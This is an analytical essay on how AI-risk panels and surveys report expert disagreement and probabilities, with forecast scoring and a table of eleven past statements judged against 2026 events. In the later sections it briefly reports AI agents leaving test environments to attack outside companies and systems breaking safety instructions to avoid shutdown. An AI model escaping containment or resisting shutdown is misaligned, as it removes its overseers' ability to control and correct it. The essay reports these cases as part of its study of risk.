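The chairs of the 2009 AAAI panel described the mood of its members "overall", which obscured a subgroup leader's doubts. Researchers who disagree with an open letter don't sign it, so readers can't tell them from researchers who never saw it.

The international reports of 2024 and 2025 recorded disagreement by describing camps, such as the three on loss of control. In the conclusion of the interim report, Bengio wrote that there was "no consensus among experts about how likely these risks are" or when they might occur. He also explained, as these statements rarely do, that experts often disagree about the risks because they have different expectations about how fast AI will advance, what societies will do to limit the dangers, and how well those steps will work.

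Two experts can therefore agree about the technology and give very different estimates. Suppose both think a disaster has a 20 per cent chance under weak regulation and a 1 per cent chance under strict regulation. One is 95 per cent sure that governments will regulate strictly, and puts the overall chance at about 2 per cent. The other thinks strict regulation is only 5 per cent likely, and puts the overall chance at about 19 per cent. A text that presented them as opponents would hide their agreement on the two figures a minister most needs, since ministers help to decide how strict the regulation will be.

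The camps also came without sizes. "Some experts" could be three people or half the field.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the procedure for the interim report and the first full one. Bengio and the secretariat would seek consensus within the advisory panel, which was made up of government nominees, and if they failed he would decide. Members who still disagreed with the near-final draft could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Only panel members had this option, not the writers or the senior advisers. In 2025 the senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist much more sceptical of catastrophe than Hinton.

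A vote is another way to settle wording. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the UN panel print notes of dissent and that an Advisory Council approve each report, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. Under the proposal, the council could also amend the language by the same majority, which the Initiative thought would encourage political support. A published vote would show readers the size of the minority, but a council that can rewrite sentences for political reasons may soften them. The UN panel kept full discretion over its own text.

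### Ireland's two notes

The interim edition of the international report is the only one of the three full-length editions that lists a "Differing views" section in its contents. The section contains two notes, both by Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, who was one of the advisory panel's 32 members. In one, he called the report's general tone "excessively negative" and feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever people did, which would reduce the report's influence on policymakers. In the other, he asked for more on education, democracy and the information people rely on, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

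Neither note disputes how likely any danger is. Seoighe objected to the tone and the coverage, and no member wrote a note saying the report was too mild. The silence of the other 31 is weak evidence that they agreed. Some may have thought their objections too small to print, and others may not have wanted to complain publicly under their own names. Similarly, Hulme writes in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that the IPCC allows formal minority reports on its summaries for policymakers, but hardly anyone uses them.

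Seoighe was still Ireland's member in January 2025 and described his role as connecting the project with Ireland's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025). Near the front of that edition, Bengio wrote that "most of the time, in most applications", AI helps people and organisations to be more effective. This partly addresses the complaint about tone, whether or not Seoighe prompted it.

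The contributors to both editions wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but did not list the questions there. By 2026 the writers saw "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings. They may well have been right, but neither phrase includes a number.

### Government backing is a separate matter

Governments supported the international reports by nominating advisers, which did not commit them to any finding.

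| Text | Governments and organisations behind it | Position of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN nominated advisers | Nominated an adviser |
| First report, January 2025 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers | Nominated an adviser |
| Second report, February 2026 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers | Withheld support |
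| Members of the UN panel, February 2026 | 117 countries voted for them | Voted against |

The United States is the only country listed in the 2025 edition but not in the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues wrote of "over 30 countries and international organisations", a combined count that could be misread as an increase in the number of countries. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Department of Commerce, which had supplied the American adviser in 2025, did not explain why. The US had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January, so a general retreat from international bodies is at least as plausible an explanation as disagreement with the findings.

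The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its artificial intelligence panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The US representative, who had asked for a recorded vote, opposed the panel as a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' summary of the debate, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, alleging that the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

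These objections could not have concerned the panel's scientific findings, because the panel did not publish its report until five months later. Neither the objections nor the 117 votes in favour are good evidence of whether those findings are correct. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the panel in a personal capacity despite their government's vote.

The British representative urged the new members to agree on how they would handle scientific disagreements and to publish the procedure.

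### Nine experts at 1 per cent and one at 50

Suppose ten panel members estimate the chance that AI will cause a disaster that kills more than a million people before 2036. Nine say 1 per cent and one says 50 per cent. The median, the middle value when the estimates are in order, is 1 per cent, while the mean is 5.9 per cent.

| Procedure | What the panel would probably print |
|---|---|
| The chairs sum up the mood | "The panel was sceptical overall that such a disaster would happen." |
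| Only those who agree sign | "Such a disaster is very unlikely," with nine names |
| The text describes camps | "Some experts think such a disaster very unlikely, while others think it as likely as not." |
| Members may add a note | "Such a disaster is very unlikely," with one named member's objection in an appendix |
| Members affirm broad agreement | "Such a disaster is very unlikely," with a general disclaimer |
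| Members vote | "Such a disaster is very unlikely," approved by nine votes to one |
| Members answer an anonymous poll | "The median estimate was 1 per cent and the mean 5.9 per cent, with a range from 1 to 50." |

A reader who saw only the sentence about camps might guess that the panel had split five to five, while one who saw the sentence with a general disclaimer would have no reason to suspect that any member was seriously worried. The vote shows that one member disagreed but not by how much, and that member might have preferred "unlikely" to "very unlikely".

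Even the poll can mislead if the panel prints only one average. If the worried member's estimate rose from 50 to 100 per cent, the median would not change. The mean would rise, but the current mean of 5.9 per cent, a figure no member believes, is also what the panel would report if all ten members had given that figure.

A government deciding how much to prepare has a simple reason to use the mean. If each expert is equally likely to be right, there is a nine in ten chance that the correct figure is 1 per cent and a one in ten chance that it is 50 per cent, which averages to 5.9 per cent. A government that used the median, 1 per cent, would prepare for a danger about one-sixth as likely.

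But the experts may not deserve equal weight. If the government gives the worried member only a 1 in 100 chance of being right, the overall figure falls to about 1.5 per cent. Some forecasters instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which reduces the pull of an outlier and would give about 1.6 per cent from the same ten answers. Because the result depends so much on the method, readers need the individual estimates as well as the average.

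### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has polled AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (AI Impacts, 2025), published at the end of October 2025, still described the 2024 results as "coming soon". The 2023 figures are now a historical record of what researchers thought that October, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared and before the first reasoning models.

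The sample grew from 738 people in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023, when the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues. About 15 per cent of them took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results.

For one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). As with the ten experts, a minority with high estimates pulled the mean well above the median. This minority was large, though, with roughly 40 per cent of respondents seeing more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk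 and P(doom)?* (2025).

Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer the survey. AI Impacts tried to limit this by describing the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress, and by paying people to take part. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left because of the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of machines smarter than people also gave a median of 5 per cent.

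That check makes it unlikely that committed safety researchers produced the result. It also makes the 5 per cent harder to interpret, because people who could barely remember thinking about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. Many respondents may have written 5 per cent to mean "small, but not zero".

Nobody knows how the 85 per cent who did not respond would have answered. But half of the 2,778 respondents is 1,389, so even if all the non-respondents thought the risk was zero, well over 1,000 published AI researchers put it at 5 per cent or more. That was several times the number who had signed the sentence on extinction on the day of its release.

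### How the question and the audience change the answer

AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. The mean answer was 16.2 per cent for the version without a time limit and 14.4 per cent for the version that added "within the next 100 years". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the second figure. The second mean should be lower, since an event can't be more likely within a century than over all time, but the difference is surprisingly small. This suggests that respondents either expected any disaster to come within 100 years or gave little attention to the date.

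The remaining version was about extinction caused by humans failing to control advanced AI. Its median was 10 per cent, twice that of the general question, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent. But random groups of that size should have similar opinions, so the wording probably raised the estimates, perhaps because naming a cause made extinction easier to imagine.

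A 2023 survey on existential risk by the Forecasting Research Institute showed a far larger effect. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a change of wording altered the estimated probability by a factor of 750,000, enough to turn 5 per cent into 1 in 15 million. People evidently have trouble putting numbers on very rare events, and a poll that uses only one wording can't reveal the problem.

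Answers also depended on who was asked. Before a public event at Harvard University, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the general AI Impacts question. The mean answer was 50.5 per cent and the median was between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk* lists as likely reasons for the gap that the audience had chosen to attend an event on existential risk, that they answered more than two years after the researchers, when AI was much more capable, and that the question had been changed.

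No group is ideal to survey about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree* reports that many of the AI experts it surveyed were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Polling only people who have studied the risk closely would avoid this problem, but many of them study it because they were already worried.

Some polls also ask about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Like signing an open letter, supporting a slowdown does not show how likely a researcher thinks a catastrophe is.

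### The AAAI survey of 2025

In 2009, AAAI's panel chairs wrote of "overall skepticism". AAAI's 2025 presidential panel reported figures from a survey of 475 respondents. Of these, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI, and about 114 people chose neither answer.

If the 475 respondents were a random sample of AI researchers, chance alone would make the result uncertain by about four percentage points either way. Differences between those who answered and those who didn't could shift the result much more.

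A respondent could expect AGI within five years and still give one of these answers if they thought it would take a new method, so the result is not a forecast that AGI is far off. The answers also depend on what counts as a current method. By early 2025 developers were training models to reason at length before they answered, which one respondent might have called more scaling and another a new idea. Because "unlikely" had no numerical range, the 76 per cent may include people who saw a 40 per cent chance as well as people who saw almost none.

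### Hidden extremes and undue standing

Climate scientists debated consensus long before AI panels did. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) wrote that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement had focused attention on expected outcomes, and that the numerical estimates of those outcomes then became fixed in policymakers' minds. Since the general credibility of climate science had been established, they thought it was equally important for governments to understand the extreme possibilities that consensus "may exclude or downplay".

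Sea level was the main case. As Hulme explains, the climate scientist James Hansen thought the IPCC's projections were too low because its authors had discounted new and still uncertain research on how ice sheets move. Other scientists disputed that account in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter to *Science*, accusing Oppenheimer's group of "several misleading statements", including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk.

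The argument also applies to AI, although AI researchers do not agree even on a central estimate. Most climate scientists accepted one, and the worry was about the tail. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists public estimates of the chance of doom that run from below 0.01 per cent, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The estimates differ partly because some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others any permanent loss of human power. Bengio's figure on the list is 20 per cent, which readers could not have guessed from the reports he chaired. Vague consensus wording hides the views at both ends of this range, so it is unfair to the most confident sceptics as well as to the most alarmed.

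The usual reply is that a panel that prints every view gives weak ones undue standing. Many people believe that sound science leads everyone to the same conclusion. Hulme notes that for them, one dissenter is enough to discredit a consensus, and critics of the IPCC have relied on this. A company that wanted to delay regulation could quote one sceptical footnote for years, and a campaigner could do the same with one alarming estimate.

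Hulme also sets out the opposite case, that officially recognised minority views can strengthen a panel's authority because they show that it treated its members fairly. People accept majority decisions from courts and parliaments. Hulme recalls an experiment in which similarly qualified experts reached quite different conclusions from identical evidence, so disagreement does not show that somebody has been careless.

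The danger of giving a dissenting view undue standing is greatest when a panel prints it without saying how many members hold it or why. "Some experts disagree" gives one person the same weight as half the panel, and gives readers no reasoning to check. If the panel of ten wrote that one member put the chance at 50 per cent, and added that this member expected AI agents to escape human control as companies gave them more authority, readers would know that the view was rare. They could also follow the evidence on AI agents and judge whether the member was turning out to be right.

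## Which wordings held up by the end of 2026

How a reader can check an old finding against later events depends on the kind of claim it makes. Some sentences report what people had observed when the panel wrote, such as a system's score on a test. Later research may show that the observation was mistaken, but later events can't make it false. Other sentences describe how fast AI is progressing, as a premise for a judgement about risk. Such a premise can be true when written and still mislead, if the panel uses ten years of slow progress to reassure people about the next 30. Anyone can check a dated forecast once its date has passed, but an undated likelihood, such as "low likelihood" or "may lead to", can't be checked this way.

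Each sentence then gets one of four verdicts. It held if the evidence up to December 2026 agrees with it, and failed if the evidence contradicts it. It is still open if a future date or observation could settle it, and impossible to judge if nothing could. A vague word such as "near" keeps the meaning it most plausibly had in the year of writing. The verdict applies to the sentence and not to its writers, because a careful panel can still be wrong through bad luck.

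### Why one surprise proves little, and how hindsight misleads

The absence of an AI catastrophe by December 2026 is only slight evidence against those who warned of one. Suppose one panel gives a disaster a 2 per cent chance within ten years and another gives it 20 per cent. If the disaster doesn't happen, a reader who trusted both panels equally should now favour the first by only 98 to 80, or about 1.2 to one, because both panels thought this the more likely outcome. If the disaster does happen, the reader should favour the second by ten to one, although the first may still have been right about the odds.

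People who know how something turned out tend to think they could have predicted it. In September 2026 OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (Semafor, 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, sometimes break down. A path to this result is now easy to see. Quanta Magazine quoted one mathematician as saying that "nobody believed" in such a breakdown ten years ago, and described how work on a related set of equations, from 2013 onwards, changed people's minds.

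Experts asked to forecast such a result a year earlier found it much less obvious. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), every month. In *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. Those with low forecasts had sensible reasons. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and one expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said that June that AI was very far from contributing anything serious.

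Many of the experts with high forecasts, which proved more accurate, relied partly on a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company was close to solving one of the problems. That problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI announced the solution instead.

A reviewer can also go wrong by starting from surprising events and looking for old sentences that now seem foolish. The 11 sentences in the table below come from six statements and include both reassurances and warnings, but they are not a random sample, so the share that held up does not measure how often experts are right.

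### Eleven sentences and their verdicts

| Source | Wording | Kind of claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvitz and Selman, 2009 | "Relatively graceful, ongoing progress" | Premise | Held for 2009, failed as a guide to later decades | Progress sped up |
| Horvitz and Selman, 2009 | AI "might one day" carry out costly, secret attacks | Undated likelihood | Held in outline | Criminals use AI in cyberattacks |
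| Horvitz and Selman, 2009 | "Low likelihood of the radical outcomes" | Undated likelihood | Impossible to judge | No date or definition |
| AI100, Stone and colleagues, 2016 | Machines with long-term goals not "likely to be developed in the near future" | Forecast with a vague date | Held to about 2020, open to 2030 | "Near future" has two readings |
| NSTC, 2016 | General AI "will not be achieved for at least decades" | Dated forecast | Still open | The period ends in October 2036 |
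| Bengio, May 2024 | "Not yet any substantial evidence" that AI can automate sophisticated cyber tasks | Observation | Held for 2024 | The evidence came later |
| Bengio, January 2025 | Current AI "lacks the capabilities" for loss of control | Observation | Held, as far as tests could show | It covers the systems of that date |
| Bengio, January 2025 | Those capabilities "unlikely" in the next several years unless progress is extremely rapid | Forecast with a condition | Still open | No measure of "extremely rapid" |
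| Bengio, January 2025 | AI is "lowering some barriers" to biological and chemical weapons | Observation | Still open | Tests of plans and of laboratory work disagree |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 | Top benchmark scores | Observation | Held, one figure in doubt | One test contained many errors |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 | "May lead to catastrophic outcomes" | Undated likelihood | Impossible to judge | No event could refute it |

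Whether a wording held up depended more on the kind of claim it made than on whether it was reassuring or alarming. No outcome could disprove either the AAAI panel's reassuring "low likelihood" or the UN panel's alarming "may lead to."

### What the panels had observed

The observations mostly held up, partly because they were so cautious. Bengio's 2024 sentence on cyberattack included the words "not yet", and the evidence missing then emerged in 2026, when AI agents left their developers' test environments and attacked outside companies. The sentence was a fair account of what researchers knew in 2024, but quoting it today as a guide to current systems would be misleading.

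Those incidents are also relevant to loss of control. They can't refute the January 2025 sentence, which described older systems, but Bengio and colleagues repeated it in February 2026, much closer to the events. The incidents would refute the repeated claim only if people had found it extremely costly or impossible to regain control, and an agent leaving a test environment falls far short of that. Still, a minister who took "lack the capabilities" to mean that agents would stay where their developers put them had good reason to feel misled within months.

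The finding on biological weapons is harder to settle. When Bengio wrote in January 2025 that AI was lowering some barriers, the main new evidence was that assessors often preferred a model's written plans to those of people with doctorates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested the concern more directly, in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a working laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

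The trial used models from mid-2025, so the weaker models of January 2025 probably gave novices no more help with lab work than those did. This counts against a broad reading of Bengio's sentence. A narrow reading is still defensible, because planning is also a barrier and a trial with 153 people can miss a modest benefit. The trial is also weak evidence that the models of December 2026 are safe, since they are more than a year newer than those it tested.

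The UN panel's benchmark figures are the most precise observations in the table. Besides the scores on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, the panel reported that the best models answered about 95 per cent of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a science test at doctoral level, up from 36 per cent in 2023. The FrontierMath figure of 88 per cent almost certainly comes from an uncorrected version of the benchmark. The panel's chart ends in the spring, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced an update on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. A wrong answer in the marking key usually lowers a good system's score, so the errors may have made the models look weaker than they were. Either way, the 88 per cent is not comparable with scores on the corrected test.

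### Graceful progress

In 2009 "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" was a fair description of AI, but deep learning transformed the field within a few years.

Progress since then has arguably been graceful in the sense of smooth, but its pace has hardly been disappointing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has some evidence of this smoothness. It measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, timed by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that the system will succeed at a given rate. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fits the results for models released between 2019 and early 2025 much better than a straight line.

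Even the smoothness of progress is now in doubt. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate covers only one company, and outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

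METR's estimate also shows why the "low likelihood" sentence still can't be judged. Horvitz and Selman described an intelligence explosion as a point when computers "begin designing computers that are more intelligent than themselves". AI that speeds up the development of its successors partly fits that description, but a doubling in the rate of improvement is far from the sudden leap that other people mean by an explosion. Two readers could therefore agree on every fact in METR's assessment and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had begun.

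The malware passage had an advantage over the reassurance beside it, because a claim that something "might one day" happen cannot be proved wrong. The UN panel reports that criminals use AI to assist in cyberattacks, but this falls short of the patient, secretive malware the chairs imagined. The chairs deserve more credit for recommending research on defences before there was evidence of attacks than for the prediction.

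### Forecasts whose dates have not arrived

The 2016 sentence on machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" is still open only if "near future" meant the period to 2030, and people may disagree on the answer even then, because Stone and colleagues did not specify what would count as "intent". The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes for more than three days were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had given them. In laboratory tests, other systems have broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, which observers might call either a goal of the system's own or a side effect of trying to finish the task.

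The NSTC's "at least decades" is easier to judge. It could be proved wrong at any time before October 2036 and can be confirmed only then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows that most LEAP experts the Institute surveyed in April and May did not expect it to fail, though many people who have followed the results of 2026 will. The survey defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

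The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, a 25 per cent chance that this would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, three years after the NSTC's forecast period ends. The NSTC's definition was, if anything, harder to meet, since it required general AI to match people at all cognitive tasks. On these numbers, the NSTC's 2016 reassurance will probably hold.

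Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's scores on tests, but their AGI forecasts may not be wrong in the same way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. It also explained that someone could expect high scores and still think human-level machines are decades away, if they consider benchmarks a poor guide to the abilities that matter. A record score would give such a person no reason to expect those machines sooner. The dispute is therefore mainly about what the tests measure, which more test results alone won't settle.

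Bengio's January 2025 forecast is hard to judge for a different reason, which is that it depends on whether progress is extremely rapid. METR's November estimate is the sort of evidence that should show whether it is, but Bengio didn't say what rate would count as extremely rapid, so a doubling of the pace at one company might or might not qualify. If the capabilities appear in 2028, someone could still defend the forecast by saying that progress was extremely rapid.

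### What a number adds

The UN panel wrote that AI systems had reached gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad "significantly earlier than many experts had predicted". This claim is easier to check than most such remarks because many experts had written down their predictions, which few usually do.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 people for forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields, and the others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given this outcome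 a 2.3 per cent chance and domain experts had given it 8.6 per cent.

These forecasts have the following Brier scores, or squared errors, where lower is better:

- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955
- Domain experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835

An answer of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, so both groups did badly on this question, and the superforecasters did worse. Both would have called the result "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, which would have hidden the difference between their forecasts. With numbers, a reader can see that the experts gave the event 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Based on this question, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the experts by 3.7 to one.

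The scores do not show that 2.3 per cent was an unreasonable forecast in 2022. The forum post *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* compares forecasters' actual scores with the scores they could expect if perfectly calibrated. For a forecast of 2.3 per cent, the expected squared error is 0.023 × 0.977, or about 0.02. If a calibrated forecaster gave that figure to 43 events, about one would be expected to happen. The forecast for that event would score 0.955, but the average for all 43 would still be about 0.02. The Olympiad result alone is not enough to tell whether the group was badly calibrated or unlucky.

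Other questions from the same tournament help to tell them apart. Three concerned the best scores of language models on standard tests.

| Outcome | Chance given by domain experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
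| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. They were not independent, because better language models would raise all four results together. The table is therefore stronger evidence than a single surprise but much weaker than four separate ones. It still supports the view that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

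Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in clean energy, so they were not too cautious about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median domain expert 0.60 million. A panel that reacted to the AI results by moving every technological forecast earlier would have made these errors worse.

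Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, the experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. Expert panels could get the same benefit with little effort by asking each member for a number and taking the median, but most panels that issued statements on AI risk published no numbers.

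A forecasting score also has to be compared with a baseline. When a critic described the forecasting website Metaculus's record on yes-or-no AI questions as near chance, the company replied that its squared error of 0.207 was not like a coin flip. Answering 50 per cent every time gives 0.25, so the forecasts were somewhat better than guessing. No consensus statement on AI risk since 2009 has published enough probabilities for readers to debate whether its forecasts beat guessing.

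### Later forecasts by the expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, is a group of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The outcomes of several of its forecasts are already known or nearly known.

In late 2025 the experts forecast the best score AI would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Their median forecast was 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. AI had reached the 2030 figure about five years early, and the median forecast for 2026 was less than half of what AI had already scored.

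The forecasters underestimated GPT-5.2 by only about three problems. A reader commented under the Institute's post that the set contained just 15 problems, so 33 per cent meant five correct answers and the forecast of 14 per cent meant about two. Before GPT-5.2, each of the four leading models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

FrontierMath had a similar outcome. Murphy and colleagues report that the experts' median forecast was 75 per cent by 2030 and the public's was 50 per cent. The UN panel's figure of 88 per cent exceeded both forecasts within a year, though Epoch AI's corrections make the margin uncertain.

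The experts came closer when they forecast METR's time horizon at 80 per cent reliability. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon for any model was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Nearly all of the increase that experts expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks. Some of them may have seen the new result before they answered, which would make their forecasts look better than they were.

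The answer also depends on how METR analyses its data. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that METR's tests contain only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. For recent models, other reasonable ways of fitting the curve could up to double the 80 per cent time horizon. If Claude Mythos's result doubled, it would be over six hours, and the experts' forecast for December would already have been far too low by May. METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A forecast about this measure therefore has to specify the version of the method as well as the date.

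### When the event has happened but the question is open

The forecast on the Millennium Prize Problems is well defined but could still produce an odd verdict. The panel's question resolves as "yes" only on credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI found a solution, or that people found one with substantial AI help. OpenAI's proof settled the mathematics in September 2026, but the question will still resolve as "no" if there are no such reports by the end of 2027.

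If the Institute reports in time, the experts' 10 per cent will have a squared error of 0.81. If it takes until 2028, the error will be 0.01, and a poor forecast of AI's abilities will be scored as an excellent one. Some forecasters anticipated this delay and gave low figures for 2027 because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. Their 10 per cent may therefore have been partly a forecast of how long the award process would take.

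Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has stricter terms. An AI system must solve a problem while "operating independently", and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. The median forecast, from only 17 people, was December 2035. The expert panel forecast a different event, so its dates are not directly comparable. December 2035 is now nine years too late as an estimate of when AI could solve such a problem, although the Metaculus question remains open.

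The panel asked some of its broadest questions differently because no outside body could supply the answer. To forecast AI progress by 2030, experts estimated what percentage of the panel would then choose a description called "rapid progress". Murphy and colleagues reported the average answer, 23 per cent, as the chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that an expected share of the panel is not the same as a probability. One expert might be certain that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest something slower. Another might see a 23 per cent chance that everyone will choose it. Both would give the same answer, but only the second thinks that rapid progress has a serious chance of becoming the panel's view. Murphy and colleagues reworded their document but maintained that the problem did not affect their main findings.

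Repeating a question can at least show whether experts have changed their minds. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked experts how important AI would be by 2040. On its scale, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Because the same people answered the same question, the increase must come from their opinions, although the scale is subjective and nobody will ever score the answers. When the international reports changed "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood", readers could not be sure that expert opinion had changed.

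### Short-run accuracy and long-run danger

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether good forecasters agreed about extinction, because governments could give their view more weight if they did. It compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions from 2022 with their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so participants who were right about test scores and energy prices did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of the danger than the others.

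Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI over the long run. Participants had four months to debate and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's estimates much.

The next group of questions from the tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the domain experts gave it 9 per cent. If he has, the experts will again have been more accurate, with a squared error of 0.828 against the superforecasters' 0.980. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have a small advantage, with an error of 0.0001 against the experts' 0.0081. Neither result would settle how dangerous AGI is, because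 people who agree on when it will arrive can still disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it.

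## How a current report could state its findings

In July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that AI was moving so fast that any snapshot "requires a commitment to revision". The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027. Readers will be able to see what has changed only if the old findings were specific enough to compare with the new ones. Eight practices would help make findings comparable, though each has a drawback.

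| Practice | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Define the outcome before judging it | Members who imagine different events can't compare their estimates | Slower drafting, and harms just outside the definition get less attention |
| Date the evidence | Findings about current systems go out of date as the systems change | Readers may dismiss an old finding that is still correct |
| State the premise and what would overturn it | Readers can check the premise years before the outcome | Opponents learn which premise to attack |
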